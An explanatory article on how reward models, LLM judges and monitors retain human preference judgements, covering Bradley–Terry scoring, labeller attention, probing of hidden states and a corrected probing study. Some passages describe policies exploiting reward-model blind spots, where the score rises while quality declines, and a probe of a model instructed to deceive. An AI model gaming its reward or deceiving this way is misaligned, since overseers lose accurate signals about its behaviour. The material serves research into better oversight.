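# Measuring how much reward and oversight models retain about human judgements

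## What it means for a model to retain a human judgement

A large language model learns most of its abilities by predicting text. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, because predicting text alone does not make its answers helpful or accurate. This training generates far more answers than people could read, so developers hand most of the judging to other models. A reward model is trained on human judgements to score responses numerically. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses or grade a single one. A monitor checks another model's outputs or reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. All three are oversight models, which evaluate another model's work on people's behalf.

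An oversight model can stand in for people only to the extent that it retains their judgements. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same model. For example, a judgement may be detectable in the model's internal activations but not in its final score.

### From the criterion to the score

For example, an instruction might ask for the boiling point of water at sea level in degrees Fahrenheit, as a number and nothing else. Response A is "212". Response B compliments the question, explains in two well-formatted paragraphs how air pressure changes the boiling point, and gives the figure as 100 degrees Celsius. Only A follows the instruction, though B is more pleasant to read.

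The example is made up, but it follows the pattern of LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 such pairs that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. For one group of pairs, they took an instruction, found a similar but different one, and paired a weaker model's answer to the first with a stronger answer to the second. The answer to the wrong instruction therefore tends to be more polished.

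A human judgement about A and B passes through five stages on its way to a score:

1. The intended criterion is what the person was meant to judge, in this case whether the response follows the instruction.
2. The person's judgement is what the labeller in fact concludes after reading both responses.
3. The preference label, Y, is the record of the choice: "A" or "B".
4. The representation, Z, is the vector of internal activations that a model computes from its input X (the instruction with one or both responses) before it produces any output.
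5. The score or verdict is what the model finally puts out.

Part of the human judgement can be lost at every step. A labeller may favour B because it sounds confident. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The label then omits the labeller's reasons, so it is the same whether someone chose A for following the instruction or for being short.

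Labels (Y) affect Z only through training. When a model scores a new response, it computes Z from the text alone, so Z can contain evidence about the criterion that is present in the words of A and B but that a hurried labeller missed.

### How a reward model turns labels into scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices relate to scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the training method of that name, starts from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a person picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score r, and dividing through, gives

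P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), about 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

To build the scorer, developers add a scalar head, a small layer that outputs one number, to an existing language model. The model processes the prompt and one response, and the head computes the score r = w·z, where z is the hidden state (the activation vector) at the last token and w is a learned set of weights. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data, use this design, with one layer added to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

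Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for each labelled pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the labeller chose A, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 1.31 when the untrained model scores A one point below B, and 0.31 when it scores A one point above B. The gradient with respect to the score difference has size 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is 0.73 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.27 for the correctly ordered one, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently gets wrong.

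This loss has no term for following instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences and adds that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using. But the score can also reflect features the annotator wasn't using. If the compliant response in the training pairs is usually the shorter one, a preference for short responses lowers the loss too. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, attribute much of reward-model failure to this ambiguity. They argue that even a large set of human feedback admits several interpretations, and that models come to depend on features such as length that correlate with the labels but aren't what people cared about.

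The scalar head discards more information. Since r = w·z, any change to z perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. A hidden state with thousands of dimensions might represent "gives only a number" and "uses the wrong unit" as separate directions, but the head adds them into a single score.

An LLM judge, by contrast, usually has no scalar head and need not have been trained on preference labels; the wording of the prompt sets the criterion. A widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench supplies the question and both answers, lists qualities such as relevance and accuracy, and instructs the model to disregard order and length and to give a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or a tie. Because both responses are in one input, their order can affect the verdict. A reward model cannot have this fault because it scores each response separately. Generative reward models fall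 between the two designs, since developers train them for judging but they write a critique first and derive the score from it.

### Information, and where it can be lost

Information theory makes "how much is left" into a number. Imagine a large set of pairs like this one, with a coin toss deciding which response goes by the name A. The entropy of the label,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

is the average uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at anything. With two equally likely outcomes it is exactly 1 bit. If "A" won 90% of the time it would be 0.47 bits, as there would be less to find out. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

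I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

Suppose Z is a single signal that points to the chosen response in 90% of pairs, regardless of which response that is. Knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so Z carries 0.53 bits about the label. If the verdict copies Z but makes an independent error 10% of the time, it matches the label when the signal and the copy are both right or both wrong. This happens in 82% of pairs, and the verdict carries only 0.32 bits about the label.

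A signal that pointed to the *wrong* response nine times out of ten would also carry 0.53 bits, since anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse it. Retaining a judgement is therefore different from agreeing with it. A judge that reliably picks the polished, disobedient response over the one people chose still retains a good deal of information about their choice, whereas random verdicts contain none.

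The slide from 0.53 to 0.32 bits illustrates a general law, the data processing inequality. If a later stage depends on the judgement only through an earlier stage, the later stage cannot hold more information about the judgement than the earlier one did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) put it compactly in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*: for any function c, I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;c(Z)). (Their Y was a grammatical label such as a word's part of speech.)

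The condition matters because the five stages form two lines of processing. In labelling, the record can contain no more information about the criterion than the person's judgement did. In scoring, the score can contain no more information about the person's judgement than Z does, and Z can contain no more than the text X. The inequality does not rank Z below Y, because Z comes from the text, not the label.

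A representation Z is sufficient for the label Y when I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X), meaning that once Z is known, the full text X adds nothing to the prediction of Y. Sufficiency depends on the target. A representation that recorded only which response obeyed the instruction would be sufficient for a labeller who judged by that alone, even if it discarded tone. It would not be sufficient for labellers who also give credit for friendliness, though it would still be sufficient for the intended criterion of obeying the instruction.

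Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that BERT, an early language model, almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so by Shannon's measure the vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. A full set of hidden states is therefore nearly always sufficient by this measure, and we learn almost nothing about the model by finding that it is.

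In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) use encrypted text to show what mutual information misses. Encrypting a text does not change the mutual information between the text and its label, but an ordinary classifier can no longer predict the label. They instead measure usable information, the part that a stated class of predictors can extract. Processing can increase usable information but never Shannon information, so a small predictor may be able to extract more from a hidden state than from the raw text. Any figure for retained information in this practical sense must therefore state who or what is extracting it.

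### Decoding, influence and use

Suppose a judge has processed A and B, and a researcher reports that the human preference is "in there". In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) insist on distinguishing three things this could mean: someone can decode the preference from Z, changing Z changes the verdict, and the judge used the preference information to reach its verdict.

Decoding uses a probe, a small predictor trained on a frozen model's representation. The researcher collects Z for many labelled pairs, fits the probe to predict Y, and tests it on held-out pairs. Probes often recover information that the model's output doesn't show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work that recovered the right answer from hidden states while the model was stating a wrong one. High accuracy shows that a predictor of that kind can extract the information. Low accuracy is harder to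 interpret because the probe may be too weak, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The same review warns that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

Testing for causal influence requires an intervention. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied activations influence it. Other interventions remove a direction from the activations (ablation) or add one (steering).

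Probes can decode information poorly from activations that influence a model's output, and accurately from activations that don't. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count squares and rectangles, which it did without error. They gave it a picture of two objects and a copy with one object removed, then patched the remaining object's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the count from one to two, even though the object looks identical in both pictures and probes on object patches in those layers recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations had no effect on the count.

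Use is the hardest of the three to establish. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a criterion from the philosopher Harding that the system must use the information its activations carry about a property to perform the task. Showing that the activations influence the verdict is not enough to meet this criterion. A patch that flips the verdict on A and B may do so because the copied vector also carries information about B's length, or because it pushes the model into a state it would never reach on its own. To show use, an experiment would have to remove all the information about the property and nothing else, and find that the verdict fails in the way its absence predicts.

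*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of whether a model uses the information a probe decodes from it. The study examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model, while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a few features from a large learned set. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

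The ordering looks more reliable than the size of the gap. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested deletions on the other half, the figures were 12% and 8.5%. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False", which would be equally likely if the features carried evidence of truth or merely tilted the model towards saying "True".

Whether judges use the information they retain is still an open question. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only decodability and influence for the models they studied. Across 39 judges, how early in the network a patch could flip the verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict, so one is a poor predictor of the other.

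### Why it matters where the information went

The policy is the model that learns from a reward model's scores. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, its training responds to the quality of an answer only through the score. Longer training cannot recover what the score leaves out, so if A and B receive the same score, nothing in the reward will ever favour A. If a warm tone raises the score, further training produces more warmth. Miao and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to track improves for a time and then declines.

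If information reaches Z and is lost only at the output, a researcher can recover it without changing the model, by collecting a modest number of human labels and fitting a new predictor to the hidden states. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments, this approach recovered human preferences that the judges' own verdicts had missed. However, the new predictor inherits the faults of its labels. If the labellers chose B because it was friendly, the predictor will learn to detect friendliness and will still score very well against those labels.

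## How much a human label says in the first place

A preference label has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a question whose answer carries far less. A self-driving car needs to learn what speed, between 20 and 30 mph, its owner prefers for merging into traffic. The car could ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph. This splits the range in half, so the answer would provide a full bit if the owner could feel the difference. But a real owner can't feel it, so they pick more or less at random. Their answer still has one bit of entropy because it is unpredictable, but it contains almost no information about the speed they want.

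The mutual information between the answer and the preferred speed measures how much we can learn about the speed from the answer. It equals the entropy of the answer minus the part that comes from the owner's own noise. Here the total and the noise part are both close to one bit, so the answer gives almost no information about the speed. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses the same quantity, with an unknown reward function in place of the speed, to decide which pairs to show people.

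### The information in one label

Suppose one of two responses, A and B, is better by an amount d, and each is equally likely to be the better one, so the reward gap Δ is either +d or −d. Suppose also that the labeller chooses A with probability σ(bΔ), where b measures the labeller's attention. With b = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with b = 0 the labeller chooses at random.

Over many such pairs A wins half the time, so the label has one bit of entropy whatever the value of b. Someone who knew the gap would still face the uncertainty of a coin that lands on the better response with probability σ(bd). When bd is small, this probability is about 1/2 + bd/4. A coin with probability 1/2 + s has about 2s² nats less entropy than a fair one (a nat is 1.44 bits). Setting s = bd/4 gives

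I(Δ;Y) ≈ (bd)²/8 nats.

With bd = 0.4 this is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits.

| Attention × gap (bd) | Labels that favour the better response | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 bits |

Ten thousand labels, each on a different pair with bd = 0.4, have 10,000 bits of entropy but contain about 280 bits of information on which responses are better.

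The attention multiplier comes from Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, which also derives how many labels it takes to find out which of two responses is better. Any method that errs with probability at most α needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (b²d²)

independent labels on that pair. For a 5% error rate and bd = 0.4, the minimum is 21. A simple majority vote would need nearer 70, so the bound is optimistic. Its main use is to show how the cost grows. If the gap stays the same and attention falls to a tenth, the minimum rises a hundredfold, to about 2,000. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough.

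Xing extends the argument from one pair to a set of candidate reward functions, and the limit is again the total information in the labels. This holds even if the learner picks each question based on earlier answers. Choosing questions well can avoid wasted ones, but it doesn't make people notice more. The selection rule used by Shin and colleagues also relies on Bradley–Terry reward models, which have no attention term. If those models disagree confidently about a pair, the rule rates the pair as informative even when a labeller would miss the difference.

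### Close pairs and hidden differences

In Xing's full model the attention multiplier can differ from pair to pair, and the labeller can lean towards one response for reasons unrelated to its merit. The equation uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B:

log odds of choosing A = η + bΔ.

Here Δ is the difference the person would find after considering all the relevant evidence under the intended criterion. The default η covers the effects of order, format and eye-catching features. Attention doesn't multiply η, so η can determine the choice when b is small. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds are the difference between the two scores.

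The equation's form comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of getting the information it requires. If each unit of information lowers their net payoff by κ, the best strategy gives log odds equal to a default plus the payoff difference divided by κ, so attention is 1/κ. But this result describes choices given a particular state of the evidence, and only when the best strategy leaves some chance of either choice. It doesn't determine how often people choose A across all the states they might face. Xing therefore assumes the equation as a reduced form, a summary of behaviour that the theory motivates but doesn't prove, and the results below depend on that assumption.

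A near-even vote can arise in two ways. Two correct answers might differ slightly in clarity, with a small gap (d = 0.1) that is obvious to any reader (b = 4). Or one of two fluent answers might contain a serious error that takes an hour to check, with a large gap (d = 4) that readers barely detect (b = 0.1). In both cases bd = 0.4, and 60% of people choose the better answer. A Bradley–Terry reward model assigns both pairs a score difference of 0.4, so it penalises the serious error no more than the slight lack of clarity.

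For a merging car, it makes sense to ask an easier question, and Bıyık and colleagues design their method to do that. This works less well for hidden errors, because a developer who avoids the pairs that people find hard to judge will collect more information per label but little about the errors that people are likely to miss.

### When no score fits the labels

A single near-even vote can't reveal whether a pair is close or its difference is hidden. Votes on several pairs can sometimes show that attention varied. If every response has a score, and the log odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores, then

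(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Xing proves that a set of scores can fit the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every such cycle. They still do when attention is equal on all pairs, because equal attention only stretches or shrinks the scale, but they generally don't when attention varies from pair to pair.

Developers fit scores whether or not the test is passed, and those scores can be badly wrong. In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The table shows the calculation for one signal strength, with equal numbers of votes on each pair.

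| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | People who choose the better response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority picks the better response in every pair, yet the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. This happens because a Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's total number of wins. If 100 people judge each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. B ranks first because its advantage over C is easy to see, even though most people prefer A to B.

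In this example, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, so the majorities are consistent. But the log odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores can reproduce them. Looking for circular majorities would therefore miss the problem. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction in general terms, that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

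More votes in the same proportions won't help, because the fit converges on the wrong order. Changing which pairs people judge can help, since the same judgements on the other two pairs would have put A first if nobody had compared B with C. So the learned ranking depends on which pairs the developer samples as well as on the labellers' opinions.

The example concerns three responses to one prompt. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so they have no cycle to check within a prompt. In those datasets, the distortion would have to come from features shared by responses to different prompts, a case Xing leaves to future work.

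### The cyclic component of Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for the same pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed language models a question and vote for the better answer. The data covered 57,477 contests among 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and then kept the largest group of models connected by these pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

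The analysis finds the scores whose differences best fit the log odds for the 74 pairs, and treats what remains as the cyclic component. That component made up 4.2% of the total variation in the log odds (the sum of their squares, weighted by the number of votes). Chance would produce some cyclic variation even if a perfect set of scores existed. To measure how much, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one run in twenty. The observed 4.2% has a p-value of 0.008.

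The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates. Xing's theory predicts a loss of one-eighth of the squared size of the cyclic component, or 0.0038 bits. After a rough correction for sampling noise, the loss falls to about 0.0013 bits. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

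In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) provide independent evidence that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit these votes exactly. They rejected it on Arena data covering 129 models (p = 0.001) and on seven sets of results from chess, tennis and other games. But they also found that a single score per model predicted Arena votes about as well as richer methods. The average prediction loss was 0.6607 for Elo (a running score first developed for chess), 0.6611 for a method that gives each model four numbers, and 0.6619 for a method that tracks every pair separately. Predicting a 50% chance for each side would give a loss of 0.693.

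The cyclic component therefore seems to be real but small, and its cause is uncertain. Each vote total combines many prompts and many people, so cycles could also arise because models are good at different subjects or because voters disagree. Xing accepts this and describes the finding as consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it.

A small cyclic component doesn't show that the scores are right. If labellers favour concise answers by the same amount in every comparison, this bias adds a fixed bonus to each concise answer's score. The log odds still add up to zero around every cycle, so scores that wrongly reward concision fit perfectly.

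### What would separate attention from reward

Labels alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Xing proves that, for any rewards and attention levels, the model reproduces the votes exactly if the default for each pair is set to the observed log odds minus bΔ. In the three-response example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C would fit as well as the true 2, 1 and 0, given suitable defaults. Because the model can fit any pattern of votes, votes alone could never refute it.

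Ruling out defaults helps only a little. Any rewards that rank each pair the way the majority did will fit the votes if attention for that pair is set to the log odds divided by the reward gap, so A could be worth 2 or 200. Each pair gives only one number, the log odds. More votes make the estimate of that number more precise, but they don't separate attention from reward. Training a larger reward model on the same votes doesn't resolve the ambiguity either.

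Recovering the rewards requires either a justified assumption or a measurement other than the labels. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the labels determine the rewards up to a choice of scale. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel a default that comes only from position. An experimenter could also include some pairs with a known reward gap and work out attention from the votes on them.

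Response time is another candidate. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up at an average rate set by the reward gap until it reaches one of two barriers. Reaching a barrier determines both the choice and the time taken. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that combining the choice with the time gives a signal proportional to the reward gap, which the choice alone doesn't provide. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a similar model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when the times are ignored. If the height of the barrier is unknown, the method recovers only the reward divided by that height.

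These results may not solve the problem of hidden differences. If a hard-to-spot error slows the build-up of evidence, the rate becomes b times the gap, and both the choice and the response time depend on that product. Response time could then help distinguish a cautious labeller from a hasty one, but not a hidden difference from a small one. In a perceptual task where the experimenter set the size of each gap, Xing does find that response times carry information about that size which single choices lack, but cautions that response times also depend on how difficult the comparison is. The scale of response times can also vary between sources of data, which *ResponseRank* (2025) simulates by multiplying the times in each part of a dataset by a different factor.

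The more direct remedy is to raise labellers' attention by pointing out possible errors or giving them time and tools to check the answers. If a 60–40 vote then becomes 95–5, the responses probably differed in a way the labellers had missed (assuming the help didn't persuade them of something false). If the vote hardly moves, the responses are more likely to be close in quality. Xing argues that methods for helping people supervise AI should be judged by whether they raise attention on the comparisons that matter.

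### Which quantity people compare

All of this assumes that there is an agreed reward gap for the labeller to perceive. When people compare sequences of actions, researchers also have to decide what the gap is a difference in. Most methods assume that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during each sequence. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which measures how far each sequence falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

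regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given position onwards.

For example, suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step and starts four steps from its goal. One sequence moves two steps towards the goal and another moves two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first theory predicts an even split. The regret of the first sequence is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the regret of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With the logistic function, the second theory predicts that 98% of people will choose the first sequence.

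Knox and colleagues tested both theories on a delivery game played on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught people the rewards as sums of money, asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes, and removed those who had misunderstood the game. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Each label therefore gave about 0.11 bits of usable information to a predictor that assumed partial return and about 0.18 bits to one that assumed regret.

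The wrong assumption can also leave the goal undetermined. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long sequences by the same amount, so it doesn't change the predicted preferences. But it can change the best policy to avoiding the goal and moving indefinitely, as when each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Regret changes when the best policy changes, and Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to identify the best policies.

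In practice, regret's advantage was largest when data were scarce. With training sets of about 180 preferences or more, assuming either regret or partial return led to near-optimal routes in the delivery game. Using regret also means assuming that people can recognise good play, which is less likely in a difficult task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that partial return rarely describes accurately how people compare sequences, but accepts that regret doesn't describe all human preferences either.

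People can also switch between judging by regret and judging by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to use either theory brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. A label's meaning therefore depends partly on the instructions that came with it. The researchers note that the difference between the theories mostly disappears for single responses from a language model, but they expect it to matter more as developers train models on longer sequences of decisions.

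## Probing a model's hidden states for preferences

Researchers can also train a probe to predict recorded choices from a model's hidden states. Fitting a probe takes little compute. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed about 40 minutes on two graphics processors to fit a probe for one property to a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

### The procedure

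For pairs of responses with a recorded choice, the usual procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the model, so that fitting the probe cannot change the hidden states.
2. Choose where to read. Run the model on the prompt with each response separately and take the hidden states from one layer. There is one state per token, so either keep the last token's state or average over many tokens to get a single vector z.
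3. Subtract the two vectors: Δ = z(A) − z(B).
4. Fit a regularised logistic regression, P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·Δ). This means choosing the weights w that minimise the sum of −log σ(w·(z(chosen) − z(rejected))) over the training pairs, plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights.
5. Test on pairs that played no part in the fitting, and count how often w·Δ has the right sign.

The penalty matters because hidden states have thousands of dimensions. When these outnumber the training pairs, a probe without a penalty can usually fit any labels, including random ones.

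The best layer to probe depends on the model. In Skywork, a 32-layer reward model, *reward-lens* (2026) finds that the preference takes shape about 90% of the way through the network. Huo and colleagues compared four layers in each of two reward models and got the best results from the last. This makes sense for reward models, since training adjusts their final state to suit the scalar head, but there is less reason to expect it in models that weren't trained to score responses. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which fits linear heads to frozen models of images and text, reports that probe depth affects which signals are extracted. Anyone who tries several layers should choose between them on a separate validation set, because choosing the layer with the best test result inflates that result.

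### A probe on differences is a scorer

The probe receives the difference between two states, so it may look like a test of whether the model compares responses. But

w·Δ = w·(z(A) − z(B)) = w·z(A) − w·z(B) = s(A) − s(B),

where s(A) = w·z(A) depends only on response A and its prompt. The probe gives each response a score and subtracts one from the other. It is a Bradley–Terry reward model in which only the scalar head has been trained, so its accuracy can't show whether the model stores preference as a comparison.

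A probe can do worse at labelling single responses "chosen" or "rejected" than at ranking pairs, even when its scores are the same in both tests. Suppose it scores each response without seeing the other one. On an easy prompt, it gives the chosen response 3 and the rejected one 2. On a hard prompt, it gives them −1 and −2. With a cut-off at zero, it labels both responses to the easy prompt "chosen" and both responses to the hard prompt "rejected", so it gets half of them right. Subtracting the scores within each pair ranks both pairs correctly. The gap between 50% and 100% arises because scores for different prompts have no common zero, so it is not evidence of how the model stores preferences. A fair comparison would use the single-response probe to rank the same pairs.

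Testing whether a model stores a comparison between two responses requires a nonlinear network that takes both hidden states as input and can compute something other than a difference of scores. This network should then be more accurate than a similar one that scores each response separately.

### How 95.2% became 64.7%

In *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) looked for human preferences in Ouro-2.6B, an open language model that passes its hidden states through the same block of layers up to four times. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection from the AI company Anthropic containing pairs of conversations that differ only in the final reply.

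The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported that a small network trained to compare the hidden states of two replies reached 95.2% accuracy on 8,552 test pairs. A linear probe on the difference between the hidden states reached 84.5%, and a probe that labelled single replies got 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin concluded that the model stores preference mainly as a comparison. The third version, from later that year, withdraws most of the original claims and gives new accuracies of 64.7% for the network, 61.5% for the linear probe and 54.9% for the single-reply probe.

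The 95.2% figure came from the way the test was set up. It was suspicious from the start because, by Kirin's own figures, reward models trained in full on this dataset reach 72–75%, and people disagree with 25–30% of its labels. The first version instead attributed the figure to the evaluator measuring how consistent the model was with its own values. It also examined 30 of the evaluator's errors and found that many of the human labels looked wrong.

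The evaluator gives a positive score when it favours the reply it receives first. Its score for a pair is o + d when the preferred reply comes first and o − d when it comes second, where o is its lean towards the first position and d is its lean towards the preferred reply. After two passes through the training data, o averaged 1.26. A pair with d = 0.3 would score 1.56 with the preferred reply first and 0.96 with it second, so the evaluator would choose the first reply in both orders. The test always put the preferred reply first, so choosing the first reply always counted as correct. When Kirin reran the test, the evaluator was right on 94.9% of pairs in that order and 19.2% in the reverse order.

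The check is to score both orders and ask whether the preferred reply does better on average, which cancels o.

| Passes through the training data | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy using both orders | Average lean (o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 95.2% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.2% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 62.4% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The apparent peak at two passes came from an order bias that grew and then disappeared. The first version had attributed it to a lucky learning-rate schedule that stopped the evaluator from overfitting. Kirin had checked for order effects by correlating the scores from the two orders, and the results, −0.92 to −0.97, looked reassuring. The check missed the bias because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Accuracy during training, when the order was random, had stayed between 60%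 and 70%, but the first version dismissed this as artificially low.

The linear probes had a different fault. Many of their test rows were training rows with the sign reversed. Kirin made two rows from each pair, Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels, and then split the rows randomly between training and test. Since w·(−Δ) = −w·Δ, a probe that classifies a training row correctly also classifies its mirror image correctly. The probe had 2,048 weights and only 1,000 pairs to fit, so it could easily fit its training rows and therefore get their mirror images in the test set right.

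The same kind of leak pushed the single-reply probe below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that had learned to recognise the conversation tended to give the test reply its partner's label. The first version treated the resulting 21.75% accuracy as its main evidence that single states don't contain preference. Splitting the data by pair prevents this leak. Counting the pairs that appear in both the training and test sets verifies the split, and the count should be zero.

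Truncation made the results too low. A second version of the study fixed the leak and reported 56.5% for the linear probe, but the software cut long conversations after 384 tokens, which removed the end, the only part where the two replies differ. This left identical inputs in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs were already identical. For all 649 pairs, Δ was zero, so the probe's score was zero, and the scoring rule counted any score that wasn't positive as an error. Giving these ties half credit raises 56.5% to 60.6%. Counting identical inputs reveals the problem, and keeping the end of each text and scoring ties as one half corrects it. With those changes, the probe reaches 60.6% on the states from all four passes through the block and 61.5% on the last pass alone.

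The corrected results give little evidence that the model stores a comparison between the two replies. When the single-reply probe ranks the same pairs, it scores 0.7 points below the difference probe on the last pass, a gap Kirin could not distinguish from zero. A small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately reaches about 65%, similar to the evaluator that receives both. In Kirin's main comparison, a network that reads both replies together did slightly better than one that scores them separately, but the result was inconclusive.

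### Whether the probe learned the task itself

Even a correct accuracy figure can be hard to interpret. In Kirin's study, a linear probe recovers the preference in about 61% of pairs and a small network in about 65%. The extra four points could come from information that the model stores in a form a linear probe can't extract. Or the small network could have learned to predict, from other information in the states, which replies people tend to like.

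Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe can learn by itself. They were testing whether the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, encode parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

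| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

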